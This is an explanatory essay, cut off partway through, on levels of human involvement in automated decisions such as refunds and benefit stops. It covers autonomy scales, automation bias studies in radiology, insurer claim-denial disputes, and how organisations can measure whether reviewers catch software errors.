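# Levels of human responsibility for automated decisions, and how organisations choose among them

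## What an automated decision is and how far a person can take part in it

An automated decision is a decision whose content comes from software. For example, a bank's program may turn down a loan application, a shop's website may grant a refund, or a public agency's computer may classify a claimant as no longer eligible for a benefit. Staff may still read every case before the decision takes effect, or only the unusual ones, or none until somebody complains. The level of human responsibility is how far a person takes part in, and answers for, each decision. It ranges from full, where a person makes up their own mind about every case, to limited, where people set the rules beforehand and correct errors afterwards.

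Automated decisions do not require artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the European Union's own institutions, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both systems that learn from data and systems that follow predefined rules. A person writes a fixed rule, such as paying a refund if the order is less than 30 days old and the customer has made no more than two earlier claims. Developers train a learned model on past cases instead of writing its rule, and it then produces, say, an estimate of the chance that a new claim is fraudulent. A clerk checking a decision can read a fixed rule and see whether the program applied it to the right facts, and a bad rule is bad in the same way for everyone it covers. A model's mistakes tend to be more scattered, and a score without an explanation gives the clerk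 little basis for challenging it. Many systems combine the two, with a model that produces the score and a fixed rule for what happens above a certain value.

Software that only recommends leaves the outcome open until a person acts, while a decision made by software takes effect unless a person prevents it. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north-east of England, introduced a program that sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the program. The term "quasi-automation" describes such arrangements. The EDPS gives no count of how often the officers departed from the program, so the case illustrates the danger but not its extent. The EDPS does not class every recommendation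 system as automated decision-making, but it advises organisations to presume that a process is automated where staff rely heavily on the output, and to oversee it accordingly. Decisions in which software only advises are therefore part of the subject too.

### Two examples

Two invented cases show the range of automated decisions. In the first, a customer tells an online shop that a £20 toaster arrived broken and asks for a refund. Software checks the order, the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims, then pays or refuses. If it decides wrongly, either the shop or the customer loses £20. A wrong refusal also annoys the customer, but one email can put it right.

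In the second case, a public agency stops a disability benefit because its software has compared the claimant's file with other records and found that she no longer meets the conditions. If the finding is wrong, someone who cannot work has no money for rent or care until an official corrects it, and paying the arrears months later does not reverse an eviction. Also, while the shop has a delivery record for the parcel, there may be no database that records how far the claimant can walk on a bad day.

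### The five levels

An organisation can arrange either of these decisions in five ways, which run here from full to limited human responsibility.

| Level | What the system does | Who must act before the decision takes effect | Common shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised decision | Gives advice, such as a score or a summary | A person, who decides every case | In the loop |
| Case-by-case approval | Proposes a finished decision | A person, who approves each proposal | In the loop |
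| Referral | Decides the clear cases and passes on the rest | Nobody in clear cases; a person in referred cases | In the loop for referred cases only |
| Supervision | Decides all cases | Nobody; a person watches and can step in or stop the system | On the loop |
| After-the-fact review | Decides all cases under rules that people set | Nobody; people check samples and hear appeals later | Out of the loop |

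This ordering belongs to the present text. No law or standards body prescribes it, and other authors cut the range differently.

In the toaster case, an advised decision means that a clerk opens the claim, sees a note that the account has made three similar claims since the spring, and decides. With case-by-case approval, the clerk receives a complete proposal, "refund £20", and presses a button. The two can look alike from outside because a person handles every claim in both, but a clerk who gets advice still has to work out an answer, while one who gets a proposal needs a reason to depart from it. Under referral, the software settles ordinary claims at once and the clerk sees only the unusual ones. Under supervision, the software settles every claim while a duty manager watches the totals and can halt payments if refunds suddenly triple. Under after-the-fact review, nobody watches as claims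 are settled, but staff check a sample every month and deal with customers who complain.

The same five arrangements feel different when the decision is about a disability benefit. A caseworker who makes an advised decision reads the medical file and treats the software's warning as one item in it. Under referral, much depends on which cases count as clear. The EDPS says a welfare system should refer cases where income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or where no document shows the claimant's hardship. If the software wrongly classifies a case as clear, the payment stops without any official having looked at it. At the most limited level, the claimant may not deal with a human until her appeal, after her payments have stopped.

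The shorthand terms in the table's last column are older and much more widely used than the five levels. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives their usual meanings. People "in the loop" take an active part in operating the system, people "on the loop" supervise it and intervene only when necessary, and a system with people "out of the loop" runs without direct human intervention. "Over the loop" generally means the same as "on the loop". People "in command" decide at a high level how the system works, which they can do at any of the five levels.

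### Where such scales come from

Engineers have ranked the division of work between people and machines for almost half a century. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale had ten levels, from a person doing everything by hand to the machine performing the whole task without help. They meant it to describe the design options, and they thought complete autonomy unlikely for the work they were studying. Later writers condensed their three-page table into a short list, which spread more widely than the table itself. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

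A single ladder cannot describe a job in which a machine does one part entirely and another part not at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four functions, each with its own rating: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying the decision out. In the benefit case, software might collect the records without help and do half of the analysis, a caseworker might choose the decision, and the payment system might then carry it out automatically.

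The four ratings also show a limit of the five levels above, which grade only the last two functions, the choice and its execution. Suppose the caseworker decides every case herself, but software selects the documents she sees. This is an advised decision, the fullest of the five levels, yet the agency has automated the gathering of information, and a doctor's letter that the software left out will not affect the result. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A caseworker who receives a proposal has a different job from one who receives a file, even if both have the same title and formal power.

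Other industries made their own scales. The best known is probably the scale of driving automation, SAE J3016, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places in a line of development running from the undersea work to present-day AI. Levels designed for one field do not carry over well to another. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reports that the car industry's levels are not considered directly transferable to ships, because the operating environment is so different. There is little reason to expect those levels to suit a benefits office better.

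The newest scales concern AI agents, which are software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and execution with the agent. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver signs off on the agent's actions only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor the agent and switch it off. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), condenses these roles into four degrees of human involvement.

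The names of these levels are easy to misread. The "approver" sounds like the clerk in case-by-case approval but is closer to referral, because the agent acts alone except when the stakes are high. A clerk who must approve every action is an "operator", because an agent at that level carries out none of its own suggestions until the user agrees. The "observer" covers both supervision and after-the-fact review. The "collaborator" and the "consultant" work with an agent on a long piece of work, so neither applies to a £20 refund. Different scales can also use the same name for nearly opposite arrangements. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes one in which the "consultant" is the AI and acts only when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user and the agent takes the initiative.

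Feng and colleagues' scale leaves out the person affected by the decision. It measures the relation between an agent and its user, and they define the user as whoever asks for the agent's services, including another piece of software. The claimant whose benefit stops did not ask for those services.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the software can do, and this idea does apply to refunds and benefits. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a less capable one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of actions available to an agent. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little, even if it runs all day without supervision. A refund program that can pay out at most £20 is similarly limited. An organisation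 therefore cannot determine the right level of autonomy from an accuracy test, so somebody has to choose it.

### The necessary link and the outside corrector

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that human involvement changes in kind at one point, whereas all these ladders suggest that it decreases gradually. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

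The older scale treats this break as just one of the nine steps between its levels. In the version of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it proceeds. Suppose the agency's software drafts its notices on Monday and stops the payments on Friday unless a caseworker objects, and the caseworker is ill all week. Every payment stops, whereas none would under an approval rule. The veto arrangement is therefore supervision, even if its screen, with a list of names and buttons, looks like one for approval.

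Baum and Laux draw a second distinction, based on whether a correction can come before the decision takes effect, however many hours that takes. If the notices wait overnight and an official can withdraw one in the morning, that still counts as correction in real time, with a delay. If the payments have already stopped when the official looks, the check can only improve later decisions. They treat setting limits in advance and revising them in the light of results as a separate mode of correction. Under the five levels, the overnight queue is supervision, while the late check and the revisable limits are both after-the-fact review. Appeals fit this scheme less well, because an official who upholds an appeal does change the individual decision, but only after it has taken effect. It seems simplest to treat the appeal as a new decision in which that official is the necessary link.

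Referral as a single process does not fit either definition. Some cases go through without a person, so the reviewer is not a necessary link in the whole process, but others need one, so the reviewer is more than an outside corrector. Baum and Laux accept that which definition applies depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The practical course is to treat the clear cases and the referred cases as two processes and ask who could stop a mistake in each. For the clear cases, the answer may well be nobody, unless the organisation has added supervision or later checks.

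Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't mark these distinctions consistently. Chiodo and colleagues consider a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. They class it with on-the-loop arrangements in which the person can only stop the process, because the driver has no influence on what the route is. If the planner offers several routes, by contrast, the driver's choice becomes the result. Baum and Laux would call the first driver a necessary link, and so in the loop, if the planner cannot proceed without consent. A clerk who may only accept or reject a £20 refund is therefore "in the loop" for Baum and Laux but "on the loop" for Chiodo and colleagues. After-the-fact review is commonly called "out of the loop", but Baum and Laux count periodic checks as a delayed form of "on the loop". It is safer for a policy to state who must act before the decision takes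 effect, and what that person can change, than to rely on these terms.

Requiring a person's approval does not by itself make a process safer. If the refund clerk presses "approve" on everything, she is a gate in the strict sense, because no money moves without her click, but the outcomes are the same as if the software had acted alone. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene so that its risks fall substantially. Clicking "approve" does not meet that definition. They also hold that oversight is by its nature an outside role, so a person who is part of the process does not oversee it in that capacity. This is more a proposal about terminology than a finding, and others use the term more loosely. The EDPS speaks of oversight wherever at least one person actively monitors the system,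 evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene, which a careful approver could do. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Baum and Laux allow the same person to be both part of the process and its overseer. They warn, though, that someone who keeps the process running may lack the distance to judge it, and they suggest that a second, independent person examine the overall pattern of decisions.

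### Taking part and answering

A person's part in a decision can be smaller or larger than their responsibility for it. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The duty manager who watches the refunds has such a job. She handles almost none of them, but the shop will expect her to answer for it if the software pays fraudsters all night. The caseworker who must approve every benefit stop takes part in every decision, but she did not write the rules, choose the software or decide how long she gets for each file. Her name is still on the file when a payment stops wrongly. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes on the accountability in this way and so enables a faulty system to persist. The EDPS likewise warns organisations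 against adding a human to deflect accountability for what the system decides. The level determines how far somebody answers for the single case, but not who answers for the process that produced it. An organisation therefore also needs an accountable owner, a named senior person who answers for the process as a whole. It needs one just as much where nobody sees the individual case, though legal, professional and moral responsibility may still fall on different people.

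## A person decides or approves every case

A person acts on every case at two levels, advised decisions and case-by-case approval. An organisation that chooses either level expects the reviewer to notice when the software is wrong. How often reviewers notice errors depends on practical matters, such as what appears on their screen, in what order, and how many cases are waiting.

### From the file to the decision

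When the benefit agency uses advised decisions, the caseworker reads the medical reports, application form and notes of earlier contacts in the claimant's file. The software adds its advice, perhaps a score of 82 out of 100 for the likelihood that the claimant no longer qualifies. The caseworker weighs the score with the other evidence, decides, and writes down her reasons. She can use the score better if she knows how reliable it is and why the software gave it, so the EDPS recommends that systems give a confidence score and a clear rationale with their outputs.

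An explanation can also mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research that found simple explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and people have an incentive to get it right. Because the findings are mixed, the caseworker needs the documents as well as the explanation. If the software's explanation is that the claimant has worked 20 hours a week since May, the caseworker should be able to open the employer's record and check that it belongs to the right person.

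The caseworker may see the score before she reads the file or after she has formed her own view. If she sees a score of 82 first, she is likely to read the file looking for whatever explains it. For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests asking for the operator's own decision before showing the system's, and it mentions radiology as a field that encourages this order. The agency then saves no working time, because the caseworker does the whole job before she sees the score, but it gains a second opinion. If it stores her first answer, the system's advice and her final answer separately, it can count how often the advice changed her mind and, once the facts of a case are clear, check whether the change was for the better.

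In case-by-case approval, the clerk normally sees the proposal before deciding, because otherwise she would have nothing to approve. For the toaster claim, she sees a claim number, a proposed result, perhaps a short reason, and buttons to accept or reject. If the shop hid the proposal until she had given her own answer, it would in effect have switched to advised decisions.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS contrasts checking that a picture shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the picture shows a traffic offence. Organisations often set the time indirectly, through staffing. If the agency's software proposes 400 benefit stops a day and five caseworkers share them over an eight-hour shift, they have six minutes for each case, even if the agency's policy requires careful consideration.

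Rejecting an automated proposal usually takes more work than approving it. A clerk can approve with one click, but a rejection may require a written reason, a supervisor's signature or a fresh assessment by hand. Reasons for rejections help developers find faults, but requiring them only for rejections gives a busy clerk a motive to approve. Asking for a brief reason in both cases removes most of the difference in work.

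What a reviewer can do besides reject a proposal also matters. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "trivial monitoring" for arrangements in which a person can only accept or stop a decision, and consider them particularly prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to intervene. A clerk who can only reject a proposed refusal leaves the customer without an answer. The clerk could correct the error if allowed to change "refuse" to "pay £12".

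Finally, the organisation has to decide what to record. A log with just the result and the approver's name shows only that somebody clicked. A better log also includes what was on the screen, the system's output, the documents the reviewer opened, the time she took, her answer and her reason. A reviewer may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, but one second is too short to review a medical file.

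### Automation bias

Even a conscientious reviewer with enough time may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an output, or to stop checking it for errors, because a system produced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision-support software.

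*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, Radiology, 2023) measured the effect among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

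| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect each group's catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Even the most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The middle column shows that the radiologists also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying the system. Each such departure is a false override.

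Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate anyway, so the suggestions may not have caused the full drop from 80 to 20 per cent. Twelve errors in 40 is also a much higher rate than a clinic would tolerate.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later University of Nottingham pilot study that did include unaided reading. Ten readers examined mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the tool and 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when readers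 used the tool.

The readers coped better with the tool's false alarms. On healthy images that it had wrongly marked, they gave the correct all-clear in 39 per cent of readings with the tool and 21 per cent without it. One explanation is that readers check the marks they see but assume an unmarked image is safe. Another is that they were more reluctant to call anyone back in the second round, which would produce both changes. The study had few readers and used a set of images with an unusually high share of the tool's mistakes, so its percentages do not apply to ordinary screening.

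If the first explanation is right, omissions are the greater danger in offices too. When the benefit software proposes stopping payments because of an employer's record, the caseworker can look at that record. If the software has failed to take account of a doctor's letter, nothing on her screen prompts her to look for it.

### Approval as a formality

Automation bias affects people who are trying to review cases, but some processes give them little chance to do so. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this "quasi-automation", because the person merely rubber-stamps the results. One of his examples is the border guard who must act on software's assessment of passengers. He cites the European border agency's estimate that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

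Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Four concern the reviewer's working conditions: little time, poor qualifications, inadequate support and missing information. The fifth is that the reviewer has to adapt to a system that should serve the reviewer. He also includes heavy personal liability, because it suggests that the organisation wants somebody to blame. The last is that the reviewer lacks the authority to change results or rarely changes them. Two disputes in American health insurance show how these conditions can arise and how insurers defend themselves.

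The first concerns Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a medical procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. The software pays the claim if the codes match under Cigna's coverage rules. Otherwise it sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial. Many American states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

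In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in this way during two months of 2022. According to the internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, or about 100 hours on all the denials. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

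One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in a Maryland physician. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid seven months after the blood was taken, after an independent reviewer had judged the test necessary. ProPublica cites an internal estimate that 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

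Cigna called the story full of errors and described PxDx as a simple tool that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that the denials make up less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. According to Cigna, the check takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and the treating doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. The company also says that the system only matches codes and uses no AI, and that medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

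Much of this is compatible with the reported numbers. If the software pays 94 per cent of claims, 300,000 denials would come from about five million claims. The main disagreement is over whether the doctors reviewed anything. ProPublica later published four examples from Cigna of facts the story misstated or left out. None concerned the time spent per case.

Refusing cheap tests by a published rule is defensible, since a doctor may have little to add to a comparison of two codes. The former Cigna executive who led the system's development told ProPublica that examining each denial by hand would be inefficient and require many more medical directors. His argument supports the most limited level of human responsibility, with fixed rules and an appeal, but it does not justify putting a doctor's signature on the letter, which leads the patient to believe a doctor has considered the case.

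Patients sued Cigna in California, and in 2025 a judge allowed part of their case to proceed. He relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). In October 2026 the plaintiffs, whose allegations remain unproven, asked to represent a class of three million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

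The other dispute is about nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The details here come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers. It reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the company applied the target to an average over many patients, staff could still extend one stay, but only by shortening others.

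The lead plaintiff in the resulting lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint is the source of an often-repeated "90 per cent error rate", which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Those who did probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the figure is not an estimate of the error rate across all denials.

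UnitedHealth has replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This describes an advised decision. If the reported target existed, however, staff were formally allowed to depart from the estimate but had a personal reason not to, and more time for each file would not have changed that.

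### Whether the pair beats person or software alone

A reviewer who misses many errors may still be worthwhile if the reviewer and the software together make fewer mistakes than the software would alone. The best-known summary of the evidence up to 2024 is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that pools the results of more than a hundred studies. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), it found that combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding AI improved performance when the person was more accurate, but adding a person reduced it when the AI was more accurate.

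The last result looks odd at first, but simple arithmetic makes it less so. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, and the reviewer wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct decisions. The share of wrong results after review is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

and review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions and wrongly departed from 17.7 per cent of the correct ones. If they reviewed 1,000 suggestions, of which 300 were wrong, they would correct about 137 and wrongly depart from about 124, a small net gain. If only 50 were wrong, they would correct about 23 and wrongly depart from about 168. At these rates, their review reduces errors overall only when the software is wrong in more than 28 per cent of cases. For the inexperienced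 radiologists, the threshold is about 51 per cent.

These thresholds illustrate the mechanism and should not be used as benchmarks. Assigning a BI-RADS rating leaves room for judgement, and a clerk doing a simpler task, such as comparing a delivery date with an order, would wrongly change far fewer correct decisions. Reviewers may also change their behaviour as the software improves. The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrongly stopped benefit does more damage than a wrongly paid refund. The financial value of review must be calculated separately. Even so, a more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to change wrongly, so an organisation that upgrades its software may need more careful reviewers for review to remain useful.

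In a 2025 study described by the EDPS, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system designed to limit bias, some from a system without that design, and some received no recommendations. The researchers found no tendency to follow fair recommendations more than unfair ones. Participants also tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. The Nottingham pilot similarly suggests that reviewers may fail to correct a tool when it misses a cancer, though not when it raises a false alarm. Neither study directly compares a person and machine working together with the better of the two working alone, so the 2024 average remains the general estimate.

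An average over experiments can hide workplaces where review works. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate, and software shows them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

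The call workers were making real decisions with consequences, and the software's errors came from an actual fault. The workers had also heard the caller's account and could consult the county's records, so they had their own reasons to doubt a score. The radiologists had the image and the suggestion, while a medical director with 1.2 seconds per case has only the software's result. The county's case disproves the claim that people always defer to software, though a single county cannot show how common good review is.

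### Does requiring a reviewer make matters worse?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He cites evidence that people often fail to correct algorithms, and says that policies requiring oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do it (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). In his view, these policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to its reviewers as the protection instead of defending the system on its merits. The agency can then avoid accountability when people suffer harm. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

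A medical example supports his concern. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its makers expected oncologists to catch the mistakes. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. The EDPS adds that relying on reviewers can discourage proper testing, because an organisation may assume the reviewers will find any remaining faults.

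One can reply to Green that bad review in some cases does not discredit review in general. The Allegheny workers had their own information and did correct errors. Wagner criticises rubber-stamping as sharply as Green does, but concludes that organisations should give reviewers more time, training and power to decide. In his view, an organisation should lose the legal advantages of involving a person if that person can only rubber-stamp.

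The disagreement depends largely on what an agency would do if review were not required. If it would otherwise test its software thoroughly or abandon it, Green is right that a nominal reviewer makes matters worse. If it would run the same software without review, even a mediocre reviewer may save some claimants from having their benefits wrongly stopped. Which is more likely will differ between agencies. Defenders of review have no good argument against Green's demand for evidence, and they hardly need one, since a reviewer who catches errors can pass a test. The Allegheny result shows that good review is possible, but it is little evidence of whether the benefit agency's own caseworkers achieve it with six minutes a file.

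### Conditions for effective review

Five conditions recur in this evidence: information, time, competence, authority, and freedom from penalties for disagreeing. The law has its own tests of meaningful involvement, but organisations need these conditions for practical reasons even where no law applies.

The reviewer needs some information from outside the system under review. If a caseworker sees only a score and a summary written by the same software, she can check whether the two agree with each other but not whether they fit the claimant. She needs the original documents and, in doubtful cases, a way to contact the claimant. Before deciding how many cases each person handles, the organisation should run a trial in which staff review typical and difficult files properly, and use the results to set the time allowed for review. If it cannot give every case that much time, another level of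 human responsibility may suit the decision better than rushed approval.

Competence includes knowledge of the subject and of the system's usual mistakes. Experience helped the radiologists but did not fully protect them. The EDPS recommends training with examples of system failures and cites research showing that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. A benefits agency could use past cases where the software confused two people with the same name or treated a one-off payment as a monthly wage.

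A written right to override software may mean little in practice if managers treat each override as a problem. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support, and advisers could change the result. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

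Penalties for disagreeing with the software can be indirect, such as a target tied to its estimate or a scorecard that counts only speed. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that staff may also serve the company's interests without being told to. Managers can counter this by judging reviewers partly on the errors they find and miss, and by praising a well-founded override even when the software later turns out to have been right. For the most serious decisions, the EDPS describes having two people assess the case without knowing each other's answer, so the second reviewer cannot simply defer to the first.

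### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organisation can meet all five conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The rate at which reviewers agree with the system is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not show whether they catch errors. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, the Spanish police's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Officers who made no mistakes would produce that figure if 95 per cent of the recommendations were right, but so would officers who reversed one recommendation in 20 at random. A reviewer who rarely disagrees, Wagner's last sign of quasi-automation, is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof on its own.

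Organisations can plant errors to test directly whether reviewers are paying attention. Security staff who screen luggage by X-ray already work with a system like this, called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends such techniques to keep people attentive when real errors are rare.

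The benefit agency could start with closed cases in which the correct answer is beyond serious doubt. It would change the names, give some cases a wrong proposal and others the right one, and add them to the caseworkers' normal queue. The planted files should look like the rest, and the wrong proposals should contain the kinds of errors the software makes, including omissions such as the missing doctor's letter. Some should be wrongful stops and others wrongful continuations, because a caseworker may be alert to one and overlook the other. The computer must also prevent any planted decision from reaching the payment system.

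The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that caseworkers correct. The planted cases with right proposals measure false overrides, which matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. If caseworkers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take roughly ten percentage points. If they correct 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. A small team may therefore need months of results, and the catch rate for one caseworker will often be too uncertain to judge her by.

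The agency can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors caseworkers miss. Suppose they correct 30 genuine mistakes in a month and their catch rate is 60 per cent. The software probably made about 50 mistakes in the cases they reviewed, so about 20 wrong decisions took effect. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Obvious planted errors make the reviewers look better than they are, and frequent ones can keep them more alert than usual. The agency should therefore plant errors sparingly and compare the results with successful appeals. If claimants keep winning appeals over a type of mistake that caseworkers always catch in the tests, the planted versions are too easy.

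## What it costs to require a person in simple decisions

A reviewer who catches half of the software's errors can still cost more than she saves. A clerk who checks a £20 refund spends several minutes on a claim the software has usually decided correctly. Whether her work is worth paying for depends on how often the software is wrong and how much its errors and hers cost.

### When a decision is simple

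A simple decision, such as the toaster refund, has four features. A clear rule settles it, so two competent people with the same facts would give the same answer. The organisation already has every fact needed to apply the rule. A wrong answer causes a small loss that somebody can put right. The organisation also makes a great many decisions of the same kind.

Ivanov (2023), in *Automated decision-making*, gives a similar list of decisions that suit having nobody in the loop. They are quick, standardised and frequent decisions, made in a well-defined context where a mistake does little harm. The paper is conceptual, so the list rests on argument rather than measurements.

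A decision can be simple to make and still do serious harm. Suppose the benefit agency stops payments whenever a claimant fails to return a form within 28 days. The program only compares two dates, thousands of times a month, but a claimant who spent those 28 days in hospital still loses her rent money. The record may also be incomplete, because a form that arrived but was put in the wrong tray would not be logged. Small losses can add up too. If someone at the shop types 13 days instead of 30 into the refund rule, the program will refuse every customer who asks for a refund between days 14 and 30, and a clerk who sees one refusal at a time may not notice the pattern.

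Evidence from car loans suggests that people add little accuracy in simple cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned loan applications to human or automated underwriting, the process of deciding whether to lend and on what terms. An earlier version by Jansen and colleagues gives the sample as 140,000 applications. People and software performed about equally well on low-risk, less complex loans. Overall, the software produced 10.2 per cent higher profits and 6.8 per cent fewer defaults, because people did worse on riskier and more complex loans. Complexity alone is therefore a weak reason for bringing in a person. However, the experiment compared people and software working separately, so it does not show what a person would add by checking the software's decisions.

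### What a reviewer costs

Wages are the most visible cost. At £15 an hour, a clerk who takes eight minutes over a refund costs the shop £2, not counting training and supervision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender where a loan officer typically spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with each applicant before deciding whether to accept the software's recommendation. That may be reasonable for a loan that averages about 160,000 yuan, but not for a small purchase such as a toaster.

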